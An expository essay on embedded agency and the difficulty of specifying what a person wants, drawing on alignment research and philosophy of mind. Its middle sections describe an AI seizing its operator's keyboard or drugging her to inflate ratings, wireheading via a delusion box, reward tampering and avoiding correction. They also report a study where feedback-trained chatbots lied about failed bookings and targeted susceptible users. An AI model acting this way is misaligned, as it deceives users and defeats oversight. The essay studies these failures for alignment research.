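# What it means for a human to want something, when the human is an embedded agent

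## Embedded agents and the problem of specifying what a person wants

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In its simplest form, the task is to build a system that can follow the instruction "do what this person wants". Human assistants follow such instructions every day, but an engineer specifying this one for a machine needs to define both the person and what she wants, and both are hard to define. The person exchanges atoms with the air and food around her and has no clear physical boundary. Her wants are even harder to identify. She types messages, buys things, complains, changes her mind, and drinks too much at a party and regrets it. All of this is evidence of what she wants, but even a complete record of it might not be enough to determine which parts an AI should serve.

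Much of the difficulty arises because a person is an embedded agent, meaning one that is a physical part of the world it acts on and reasons about. The usual mathematical models of choice describe a dualistic (or "Cartesian") agent, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. For either kind of agent, a want is what the agent is trying to bring about when we interpret it as having beliefs and aims. Alignment researchers usually call the human wants that an AI ought to serve "human values", though they disagree about which wants count.

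### Choosing from outside the world

The standard account of rational choice is expected utility theory. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better, and an ideal agent picks the act with the highest expected number:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent performs act A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with the umbrella, 10 to staying dry without it, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

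If the three numbers were 4, 2 and 8 instead, her ranking of the outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella at home would now be the better choice, worth 4.4 against 4 for taking it. So an AI that had only her ranking could not determine whether to hand her the umbrella. It would also need information about how much more she likes one outcome than another.

The example also treats the walker as separate from the world. She controls her acts but not the states of the world, and no state may rule out any act. This is harmless for umbrellas, but the most ambitious models of intelligence make the same separation. One of them is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight,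 and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the agent as "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the world it acts on.

The AIXI model breaks down when the world contains another agent like AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments a program can generate, and no program can generate an environment that includes a second AIXI. The true environment is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses. People spend most of their lives among other people, so this model is a poor starting place for describing them.

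### Alexei and Emmy

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote their survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of advanced AI. They explain the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be. He never has to think about himself, and as far as the game is concerned he might as well be an unchanging, indivisible atom.

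Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and has no controller for acting on it from outside. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and it is unclear what it means for her to "choose" the best of several actions when only one ever happens. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can improve herself, and a falling rock can damage her. Demski and Garrabrant say they understand how Alexei works and would like to understand Emmy equally well. They sort what they do not understand about her into four families of problems, which they warn are entangled.

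Decision theory, in their usage, covers how an agent can choose when its own choice is part of the world it is reasoning about. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is then zero, so if it uses the ordinary rule for conditional probability to work out what would happen if it took the five, it has to divide zero by zero.

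A world-model is an agent's internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. The problems of embedded world-models arise because an embedded agent is much smaller than the world it has to model. As a result, the true world is not among its hypotheses, and it cannot work out everything that follows from its beliefs. It uses coarse concepts like tables and chairs, and may later learn that the best description of the world doesn't include them.

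Robust delegation means handing one's goals to a more capable successor. The successor might be a machine or one's own future self, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that there is no deep difference between the two for an embedded agent. The original agent cannot write out its goals in full, and the successor has to respect the goals of an agent it can see is confused.

Subsystem alignment, the last family of problems, concerns conflict inside a single agent. An agent that builds houses might start a process whose only goal is to build stairs. That process is a subagent, a part with its own goal, and it may pursue that goal at the expense of the house.

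None of this is a finished theory. LessWrong, the forum where the survey first appeared in late 2018, has an *Embedded Agency* page that describes the subject as not yet a fully formalised research agenda.

### The same problems in people

Demski and Garrabrant had mainly artificial agents in mind, but they also discuss humans. They ask how an AI that is learning what humans want could reliably identify the humans. They also imagine a capable AI trying to help a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, and its picture of the world may make no sense. The AI can also make the toddler seem to want almost anything by how it frames the questions.

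In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (23 December 2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that many, and arguably most, of the problems researchers hit when they try to specify human values are problems of embedded agents in general. He gives nine examples and ties each to a known difficulty. The table summarizes them. The third column paraphrases Wentworth in plainer words, and the last column adds the family in which Demski and Garrabrant mainly treat that difficulty, though the fit is loose in a few rows.

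| Example | Trouble for an AI serving the person | Difficulty for embedded agents | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | A cat, or the AI itself, can press the keys | No well-defined output channel | Decision theory |
| Modified humans | The AI can drug or replace the person | No boundary between agent and world | Robust delegation |
| Threats | People act on scenarios they expect never to happen | Counterfactuals | Decision theory |
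| Drinking | People drink in order to choose differently for an evening | Deliberate self-modification | Robust delegation |
| Value drift | A commitment binds someone who no longer wants what it serves | Goals that shift between earlier and later selves | Robust delegation |
| Weakness of will | One part plays clicker games while another wants to work | Parts with different aims | Subsystem alignment |
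| Quantum fields | People value high-level things, and physics describes fields | World-models at several levels; shifts in what exists | Embedded world-models |
| Unrealised implications | One new argument reverses a political position in half an hour | Not knowing all that one's beliefs imply | Embedded world-models |
| Social self-modification | People sincerely adopt the values of those around them | Others can partly read one's mind; self-modification | Decision theory, robust delegation |

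Wentworth does not try to solve the nine cases, and he thinks it would be a mistake to solve them one at a time, because the patches would pile up into a "spaghetti tower" without fixing the underlying problem. His best support for this is a case that combines several of the examples. Someone spends an evening drunk because it gives her a socially acceptable excuse to do what she wanted to do anyway. The next day she bows to social pressure and earnestly regrets it, or part of her does. The next weekend she does it again. Suppose an engineer has written two sensible rules, one telling the AI to ignore decisions people make while drunk and another telling it to trust what they say when sober. The rules don't conflict, and together they imply that she does not want these evenings. That conclusion may well be false, because she was sober when she decided to go out drinking, and her sober regret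 is itself partly a product of social pressure.

The human version of the problem is in one way worse than the one Demski and Garrabrant describe. The designer of an AI can at least hope to build it with stable goals and with parts that agree. Nobody can do this for people. As Wentworth notes about weakness of will, one would first have to decide what to align the parts to, and no single part obviously holds the person's true values.

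Observing a person from outside also helps an AI less than one might expect. Demski and Garrabrant remark that decision problems look easy from outside because whoever states the problem has already divided the universe into an agent and an environment separate from it, and that making this division is most of the work of solving the problem. An AI observing a person is outside that person in the ordinary sense, but nobody has made the division for it.

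The nine examples make a common cause plausible, but a list of similar difficulties does not show that one theory would resolve them all. One reader of the post objected that the example of unrealised implications has nothing to do with being inside the world. An infinite mind might live inside its universe and still know everything that follows from its beliefs, so the difficulty would come from being finite. Demski and Garrabrant include being smaller than the environment among the marks of an embedded agent, which makes the example relevant by definition, but the objection does suggest that the common cause has at least two parts.

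Another reader pointed out that every example also reduces to a question of the form "what is X?", such as what a person is, what a choice is, or what it is to say something. On that view, embeddedness is just one of several ways to classify the problems. Wentworth partly agreed, but he resisted the idea that the task is to draw a boundary around a word. He compared it to the development of information theory, where people had workable intuitions about information before someone found the mathematics that fitted them. We still lack the mathematics to fit our intuitions about "person" and "values". Wentworth expects that understanding embedded agents better will lead to substantial insight into human values, but he does not promise that it will define them.

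### Two ways round the problem

An engineer who doesn't want to wait for a theory of embedded agents has two obvious shortcuts. Each applies part of the dualistic model of an agent to a human.

One shortcut is to treat the person as a utility maximiser. The engineer assumes that the person always takes the best available action by her own standards, and infers her utility function from her actions. But expected utility theory is mainly an account of how people should choose, and according to the encyclopedia entry with the umbrella example, it fails to predict how they do choose in many real-life situations.

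One can make the assumption true by definition. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, to prefer something is to choose it or be disposed to choose it. The man who plays a clicker game until two in the morning then prefers the game to sleep, and this description leaves out both his weakness of will and his wish to be more productive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. On their reading, choices are evidence about preferences, but they can be misleading evidence.

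The other shortcut picks a signal that comes from her, such as typed answers or ratings, rather than something in her mind. The signal serves as a proxy for what she wants, and the AI's job is to make it as favourable as possible. This assumes a clean output channel, which Alexei has and Emmy lacks. Demski and Garrabrant also stress that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. A rating that tracks her wants well enough before anything optimises it may stop doing so once a capable system is working to raise it.

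### Learning what someone wants and pointing to it

The AI researcher Rohin Shah had summarised Wentworth's post in terms of value learning, in which an AI starts out ignorant of a person's wants and has to discover them. Wentworth replied in the comments that the problem is the more general one of pointing to values. Shah accepted this and changed his wording.

A pointer to values identifies a person's wants to an AI without listing them. The phrase "whatever is in my grandmother's will" is a similar pointer, because it identifies the instructions an executor should follow even if he hasn't read them. He learns the instructions by reading the will, but he first has to know which document the phrase refers to. If he has the wrong document, reading it more carefully won't help.

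A system that doesn't learn what its user wants still needs the pointer. For example, an AI might form no theory of her wants and instead show her each plan and wait for a yes before acting. Engineers call this keeping a human in the loop, and it leaves all the value judgments to her. The system must still make sure that the yes comes from her, and not from a cat walking across the keyboard. She also has to express what she wants in a form that the rest of the system can use, so she now does some of the pointing herself.

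Even an AI that has correctly located value in its user could have a motive to change what she wants. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. If the AI gave her this drug, her wants would be very easy to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant are looking for a stable pointer, one that refers to a person's wants without giving the AI a reason to tamper with them.

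In a separate post, *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth said that the conceptually difficult part is the pointers, not the values. Shah agreed that many problems in learning values arise because people are embedded, but he doubted that dealing with them requires a formal account of human values. He expected a common-sense understanding to be enough.

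## Why a keyboard, a rating or a prediction cannot stand in for the person

An engineer who takes the proxy shortcut gives the AI something measurable in place of the person. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* opens with the example of a keyboard. An AI talks to its operator through a screen and tries to work out what she wants from the keyboard input. Wentworth lists three ways this can fail. The AI may take control of the keyboard, by accident or on purpose. A cat may occasionally walk across the keys, and the AI may mistake the result for a message. If a programmer then adds a filter to remove the cat's input, the filter may also remove some confusing but important messages from the operator.

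That last mistake is hard to avoid, because the filter checks only the characters. If someone burns one hand and types "hlpe hpl" with the other, the result looks more like the cat's typing than her usual writing. Loosening the filter would let more messages like hers through, but also more of the cat's typing.

Unlike the cat, a capable AI might have an interest in what it types. Suppose the operator asks the AI to file her tax return and then types a mark from 0 to 10, and the AI picks whichever action leads to the highest mark.

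| Action | Mark from the keyboard | What happens to her |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 8 | The return goes in, with one deduction missing |
| Seize the keyboard | 10 | The return doesn't go in, and she can't complain |
| Drug her | 10 | The return doesn't go in, and she no longer cares |

Helping ranks last among the AI's options, but the AI might still help if the alternatives were risky. If she would type 0 after a failed attempt to take the keyboard, an attempt that works with probability p has an expected mark of 10p, which beats 8 only when p is above 0.8. An AI that would succeed 75% of the time will therefore do her taxes, while one that would succeed 90% of the time will try to take the keyboard. An engineer who had tested only the less capable AI would have seen nothing wrong.

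### Securing the channel

According to Wentworth, no physical channel carries everything the person expresses and nothing else. Voice recognition is a little better than a keyboard, but a recording can fool it and it misses a shrug. Letting the AI start out unsure which channel is the person's and learn from evidence doesn't help, because none of the candidate channels is right.

A reader of the post disagreed, arguing that output channels do exist, but that someone could hack or modify any of them, so we can't be sure where their contents came from.

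People send emails without a theory of agency, so suppose the engineer simply secures the keyboard with a sealed case, a fingerprint reader and a cryptographic signature on every keystroke. The cat can no longer send a message, and the AI can no longer type its own mark. But if the AI drugs the operator, she types the 10 with her own fingers and the signature is valid. To prevent that, the engineer has to protect her bloodstream too, and then what she reads, since a false report that the return has been submitted would also raise the mark. The engineer can't block every influence, because an AI that cannot affect her at all cannot help her. Deciding which to block requires knowing which influences leave her answer her own, and relying on the keyboard was supposed to avoid that question. Securing the keyboard also doesn't capture anything she expresses away from it.

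### Predicting what she would type

The AI could instead predict what the person would think. In their exchange under the post, Shah and Wentworth agreed that common sense doesn't help a system that has the wrong goal. An AI whose goal is to raise the numbers coming from a keyboard may recognize that a cat typed them and still have no reason to discount them. Shah hoped for a system that engineers train to follow instructions by showing it which actions people approve of. He thought such a system might learn to predict what a real human would think of each action, and then choose the one it predicts they would approve of most.

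Wentworth replied that the training data would still come from a keyboard. The most accurate predictor of that data is a detailed simulation of a human at a keyboard and her physical set-up. If the cat produced 2% of the entries, a perfect predictor will forecast an entry from the cat 2% of the time. Given the plan to drug the operator, it correctly predicts a mark of 10. We could relabel the middle column of the table "predicted mark" without changing any of its numbers.

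Shah accepted that the literally most accurate predictor has this fault. He expected training to produce something else, because predicting what a human wants takes much less computation than simulating the room she sits in. This was an empirical forecast that nobody could confirm in advance, and he did not claim it would hold for arbitrarily capable systems. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

The forecast is most plausible when the keyboard's errors are rare and random, since a system gains little accuracy by modelling a cat. Systematic errors are more worrying. If people reliably give high marks to confident wrong answers, a system that predicts marks does better by learning this habit than by learning what people want, and each such example in the training data pushes it further that way. (Paul Christiano's proposal to define a person's wants through a simulated copy of her, placed in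 better conditions, predicts something other than typing, so this objection does not settle it.)

### Where the person ends

If no signal will do, the engineer might try to specify the person herself, using a neural network that recognises humans in images. Such a network goes by appearance, and Wentworth notes that an AI could change someone in ways that don't show from outside, from drugging her to replacing her altogether. The network would still accept a drugged operator because she looks the same as before. A blood test would detect that drug, but not every other way of changing her.

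The engineer can't forbid all changes to her either, because even coffee or a good argument changes her. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, object that the usual diagrams of safe AI have arrows leading out of human evaluation but none leading in, as if nothing shaped what people intend. In their simulations, AI systems able to affect people's values changed them drastically, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences. The simulated people are very simple, so this is better evidence that the effect is possible than of how large it would be.

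One statistical tool for drawing an agent's edge is the Markov blanket. Describe the world with a set of variables and sort them into an inside I, an environment E and a boundary B. The boundary is a Markov blanket if, for anyone who already knows B, learning about the environment gives no further information about the inside:

$$P(I,E\mid B)=P(I\mid B)\,P(E\mid B)$$

For a person, the boundary B might be the state of her skin and sense organs, since the weather affects her thoughts only through them. But their state at a single moment isn't enough for anyone with a memory. A woman with her eyes shut still knows where her front door is, so her brain and her house remain correlated whatever the state of her skin. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Scott Garrabrant suggests that we might count the history of an agent's development as part of its boundary. That would account for the correlation, but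 it would make the boundary strange and very large.

The operator's brain has a Markov blanket and so does her household, so someone also has to choose the variables and say which blanket is hers. Garrabrant objects that if we start from a world already divided into objects, half the work is done before anyone looks for an agent, and the division could be wrong. Andrew Critch, whose writing on boundaries prompted the post, replied that his boundaries need not be physical and that he wants the term to cover social boundaries too. He thinks we can often express these as Markov blankets in a more abstract space. This gives the engineer more variables to choose from but no rule for choosing. A blanket also doesn't protect its contents, because the drug is inside the boundary once the operator has swallowed it.

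Garrabrant's own tool is the Cartesian frame. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define one as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that takes one of each and returns a possible world:

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot: A\times E\to W$$

In one example, a driver can take the seaside road or the highway, in rain, cloud or sun. The highway gets her there on time in any weather, so all three of its outcomes are worth 5 to her. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun. The frame is this grid of two rows and three columns. It represents the driver only as a set of options and does not specify which atoms belong to her.

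According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent controls a fact if one of its options makes the fact true and another makes it false, whatever the environment does. This definition lets us talk about someone's outputs without first deciding where her body ends, or whether her output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. In the keyboard case, suppose E contains only states in which the cat is elsewhere and the AI behaves. The operator then controls whether the screen shows "yes". If we add a single state in which the cat is on the keys and overwrites what she types, she no longer does. So whether the keyboard counts as her output depends on which states the engineer has put into E.

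Garrabrant also proves that, trivial cases aside, no agent can both control a fact and observe it, where observing a fact means being able to make one's choice depend on it. An agent that could do both could make the fact false if it is true and true if it is false, which is a contradiction. An AI that can force the mark to be 10, and can also force some other mark, controls the fact "the mark is 10" and so cannot observe it. The AI can therefore learn about the operator from the mark only if it cannot set the mark.

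The theory does not determine which frame to use, however. A company is the agent in one frame, its sales department in another and a personal assistant in a third, and all of these are legitimate ways of dividing the same world. The theory also assumes that the agent can freely choose among its options, so it offers no test for which physical systems can. An engineer who already knows who the operator is can use a frame to specify exactly what she controls. Without that knowledge, he has a great many frames to choose from, including some in which the agent is something other than the operator.

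### Tampering with the signal

When the AI seizes the keyboard, it does what researchers call wireheading. The name recalls experiments from 1954 in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat and sleep. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives four idealised agents modelled on AIXI access to a "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and rewrites what the agent observes, using a program the agent supplies.

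An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward forever. An agent with a fixed goal sets it to show whatever observations count as success, and an agent that wants to predict its inputs sets it to show a sequence simple enough to predict every time. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not keep using the box, because observations it made up would teach it nothing about the outside world. But that agent is not trying to do anything for a person, so it does not solve the problem for someone who wants her taxes done.

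The reward-seeker does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let P be the probability it gives to there being a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one. Ring and Orseau show that it turns to the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.8, the threshold is about 83%. This bound is cautious because it allows for the possibility that honest work might yield the full 1 in a world with no box. If honest work yielded 0.8 with or without the box, the threshold would be 80%, as it was for the keyboard. Like AIXI, these agents are only mathematical ideals, and Ring and Orseau call most of their results arguments rather than proofs. But the reasoning requires little more than an agent that compares two expected rewards.

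Bill Hibbard proposed computing an agent's utility from its model of the world rather than from its raw inputs. Such an agent gains nothing by faking its inputs, because its model would include the fakery. The method requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model has more pressing problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself. Even with a good model, the designer would still have to work out which part of it represents the operator getting what she wants.

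Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changing the rule that computes the reward from falsifying the information that goes into it. They illustrate both on a small grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can falsify the information by taping pictures of diamonds to its own camera. In the other, the agent starts with a faulty rule that rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the rule, and stepping on certain other squares alters it directly.

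An ordinary reward-maximiser changes its reward rule so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and then collects both. Everitt and colleagues compare it with agents that judge the future by their current rule. If such an agent foresees that a new rule would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user, the only person who could correct its misunderstanding of what she wants, and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its rule will never change, it has no reason to avoid her, so she corrects the rule and it collects diamonds.

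Another of their designs treats the user's wants as a fixed unknown and her messages as evidence about it. An AI built this way has no motive to type its own 10, because that 10 wouldn't be evidence of what she wants. But the designer has to supply the rule that connects her wants to the messages, because the AI never observes her wants and so can't learn the rule from data. A rule that assumes she typed everything, more or less rationally, can't account for messages typed by the cat or corrupted by the AI.

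Alternatively, the AI could aim at what she would have told it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as asking her and doing nothing else. A 10 she gives while drugged would no longer count, because nobody drugs her under that policy. This seems to me the most promising design for the operator's case, though it still takes her typed answer at face value.

 Neither design stops an AI from interrogating her by force in order to learn faster, as Everitt and colleagues point out.

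Their results also rely on the agent having well-defined channels for acting and observing. They considered isolating or encrypting the reward process, which amounts to the tamper-proof keyboard, but they do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up

Ring and Orseau's agents reach the delusion box by planning. A language model can learn to manipulate users with much less foresight, because training strengthens whatever happened to please them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose earlier training had made it behave safely in almost all of their tests. They trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round,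 the chatbot held conversations, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then used the new version in the next round. The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts across 28 settings, which covered therapy-style talk, travel and other bookings, advice about risky acts, and politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the advice conversations, a user was undecided about something like trying cigarettes. Simulated users who went ahead had a good time and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. It raised its ratings by changing what the user did, a mild version of drugging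 the operator.

For the therapy conversations, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward bad advice. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This version scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

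Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, though it improved the test scores. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which the second model was less able to recognise as harmful.

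No real people took part. The researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, and they call the advice set-up unrealistic. The 2% result is therefore evidence that training can find susceptible users where they exist, but not of how common they are. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and others, in which models misled real human raters in lower-stakes tasks. The chatbots Williams and colleagues trained were also small by present standards. The same behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers expect stronger training methods to produce more effective manipulation, but their attempts to train over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, were too unstable to test this.

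They think paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answer. A personal assistant needs a good deal of information about its user to be useful. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot used such information, including hints that someone was easily convinced, to select whom to manipulate.

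## When a physical system counts as wanting something

Suppose the engineer could point to exactly the atoms that make up the operator. In principle, he could then predict everything she does from physics without using the concept of wanting. To work out what she wants, he would still need a rule for inferring wants from physical facts. It would have to let him identify her wants without attributing any to her chair.

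### Interpreting Karl

In *Radical interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis poses this problem about a man called Karl. He supposes that we know everything about Karl as a physical system: the masses and charges of his particles, the fields around him, his physical history, and what would have happened under other conditions. From these facts we have to derive what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean. Lewis was more interested in how the physical facts determine the mental ones than in how anyone could learn so much about Karl.

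His answer is a set of principles that a good interpretation should satisfy. The principle of rationalisation requires Karl's beliefs and desires to make sense of his behaviour, so that what he does maximises his expected utility. Many different combinations of beliefs and desires can meet this requirement. If Karl drinks a glass of water, he may be thirsty and believe that it is water, or he may want to die and believe that it is poison, and drinking it is rational either way. The principle of charity favours the first interpretation, because it requires us to attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that we would have had in his place, given the same way of learning from evidence and the same basic values.

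Other principles concern language. Adrian Piper's chapter *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* explains that Karl's beliefs should ordinarily show in what he is disposed to say, and that his attitudes should be the same whether described in his language or in ours. Piper adds that Lewis found it hard to state a corresponding principle for desires. An engineer trying to infer the operator's wants from her typed answers would have needed the principle for desires most.

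Charity is also awkward for an AI to apply. Humans can usefully interpret each other by asking "what we would want in his place", but an AI that did this using its own basic values would attribute those values to Karl. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and he widened it to include others of Karl's kind. What humans in general want is then evidence about what Karl wants, though someone has to specify which kind he belongs to.

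*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises Daniel Dennett's three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as most people do with their computers. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, if a football match is on in a pub where people are discussing AI, we expect the football fans to know the score and the others to remember the conversation.

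For Dennett, having beliefs and desires means being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well. The pattern in the behaviour is real, but only someone using the stance can see it. Rohin Shah, commenting on the summary, gives the example of superintelligent Martians who can calculate our every move from physics and so don't need to see us as agents. jbkjr thinks introspection gives us no better access to our desires, because a person who notices her own desires is applying the intentional stance to parts of her own mind.

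Humans pass Dennett's test as well as anything does. But Shah also points out that past success at prediction doesn't explain why the strategy should keep working in new situations. He was worried about AI systems, but the same problem applies to their human operators, since a capable AI may offer them choices that no human has ever faced. jbkjr agreed that a model that still predicts well in new situations would have to match the causes of the behaviour closely.

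### Rocks that run programs

An interpreter who may use any mapping from physical states to mental ones can find a mind anywhere. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, C in four seconds. A rock lying in the sun gets warmer each second, so it goes through four states too. If we label them A, B, A and C, the rock has run the program. The same method works for a program that simulates Karl, given a longer list of labels.

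Trivial wants don't even require a program. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) notes that we could say a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. It also repeats a standard result from work on inferring goals from behaviour, that anything a system does is consistent with a utility function that gives every outcome zero, because no action is then worse than another.

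One reply is to require the mapping to respect causal structure. A program determines what would have happened if someone had typed something else, and our labels for the rock cover only the four seconds that occurred. Another reply is to require a simple mapping. The list of labels is as long as the run itself, so whoever wrote the list did all the computing. (Vanessa Kosoy's physicalism, a much more ambitious theory, includes its own formal condition for when the world runs a program.)

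Causal structure does less to rule out trivial wants. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), the interpreter knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The interpreter describes the system's beliefs and goal together as an imagined world, called a teleo-environment, that receives the system's actions, sends back sensor readings, and sometimes registers a success. An interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the chance of at least one success in that world.

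McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has a permissible interpretation, and that every deterministic system has one on which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. The interpreter supposes the system believes that any deviation from what it actually does would make success permanently impossible. Such an interpretation exists for a thermostat and, if people are deterministic, for the man who plays a clicker game until two in the morning.

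The framework therefore permits a vast number of different accounts of what a human wants, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that it has no way to rank them. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on real agents' memory and reasoning, since it isn't useful to explain a person's behavior by a belief that she must do whatever she does.

The framework also makes beliefs hard to separate from wants. Suppose a man shouts a warning to a swimmer and can't tell whether she heard, though she probably did. If she did, shouting again makes no difference, so he should act as though she hadn't heard and shout again. An interpreter going by his behaviour may conclude that he believes she didn't hear. McGregor and colleagues show that, for agents without limits on their reasoning, it is always permissible to attribute beliefs that update as if the agent had not yet succeeded.

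### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use simplicity to restrict the interpretations. They compare two kinds of description. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal plus a procedure for pursuing it. The observer starts with even odds between the two and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{G}{G+D}$$

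Here G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the candidate agents, and D is the same average over the candidate devices.

Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that could support the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues place it on the knife edge between the two descriptions. They give no figures for it, but a made-up example shows how the comparison works. Suppose a thermostat takes twenty readings, ten cold and ten warm, and turns the heating on at every cold reading and off at every warm one. A device may have any fixed probability p of heating a cold room, and the observer considers all values of p equally likely. The average probability of ten heatings out of ten is

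$$\int_0^1 p^{10}\,dp=\frac{1}{11}$$

The warm readings contribute another 1/11, so D is 1/121.

For the agent, the observer considers three equally likely goals, which are to keep the room near 20 degrees, to make it as hot as possible, and to make it as cold as possible. An agent takes the best action for its goal except when it makes an error, and its error rate may also be anything from 0 to 1. If the goal is 20 degrees, the thermostat has made no errors in twenty decisions, which has an average probability of 1/21. Either of the other goals would imply ten errors, and they contribute almost nothing. G is therefore about 1/3 × 1/21 = 1/63, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is

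$$\frac{1/63}{1/63+1/121}\approx 0.66$$

The agent hypothesis does better because it uses a single error rate for all twenty decisions, while the device hypothesis needs one probability for cold rooms and another for warm ones. But if the observer had listed six goals, and the three extra goals had fitted the behaviour badly, G would be 1/126 and the probability of an agent would fall to 0.49, even though the thermostat behaved the same way.

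Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation, and each difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
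| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changes balloon on the way, if goals are fixed | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| The same path, if goals can change | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The third path shows that a clumsy agent still counts as an agent, which is encouraging for people. People also change their minds, so an observer who assumes their goals are fixed might mistake them for devices. The observer has to allow for changes of goal but treat each one as unlikely, because otherwise he could explain any path as the pursuit of one goal after another.

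This method should classify a human as an agent. A mechanical description of Karl would have to cover billions of neurons, while "he wants to catch the 9.15" predicts most of his morning in six words. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but saying that the network wants to win is easy.

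The observer still has to decide which goals to list and how likely each is beforehand. If he lists every computable goal and every computable device, one of the devices will be a program that takes any goal and works out the best action. Karl's description as a device is then longer than his description as an agent by at most the fixed length of that program. The evidence that he is an agent can't exceed that amount, however long anyone watches him. Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that also penalise long computations, which greatly weakens this effect. They also assume that the observer already knows which system he is looking at and what its inputs and outputs are.

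### Changing what actions do

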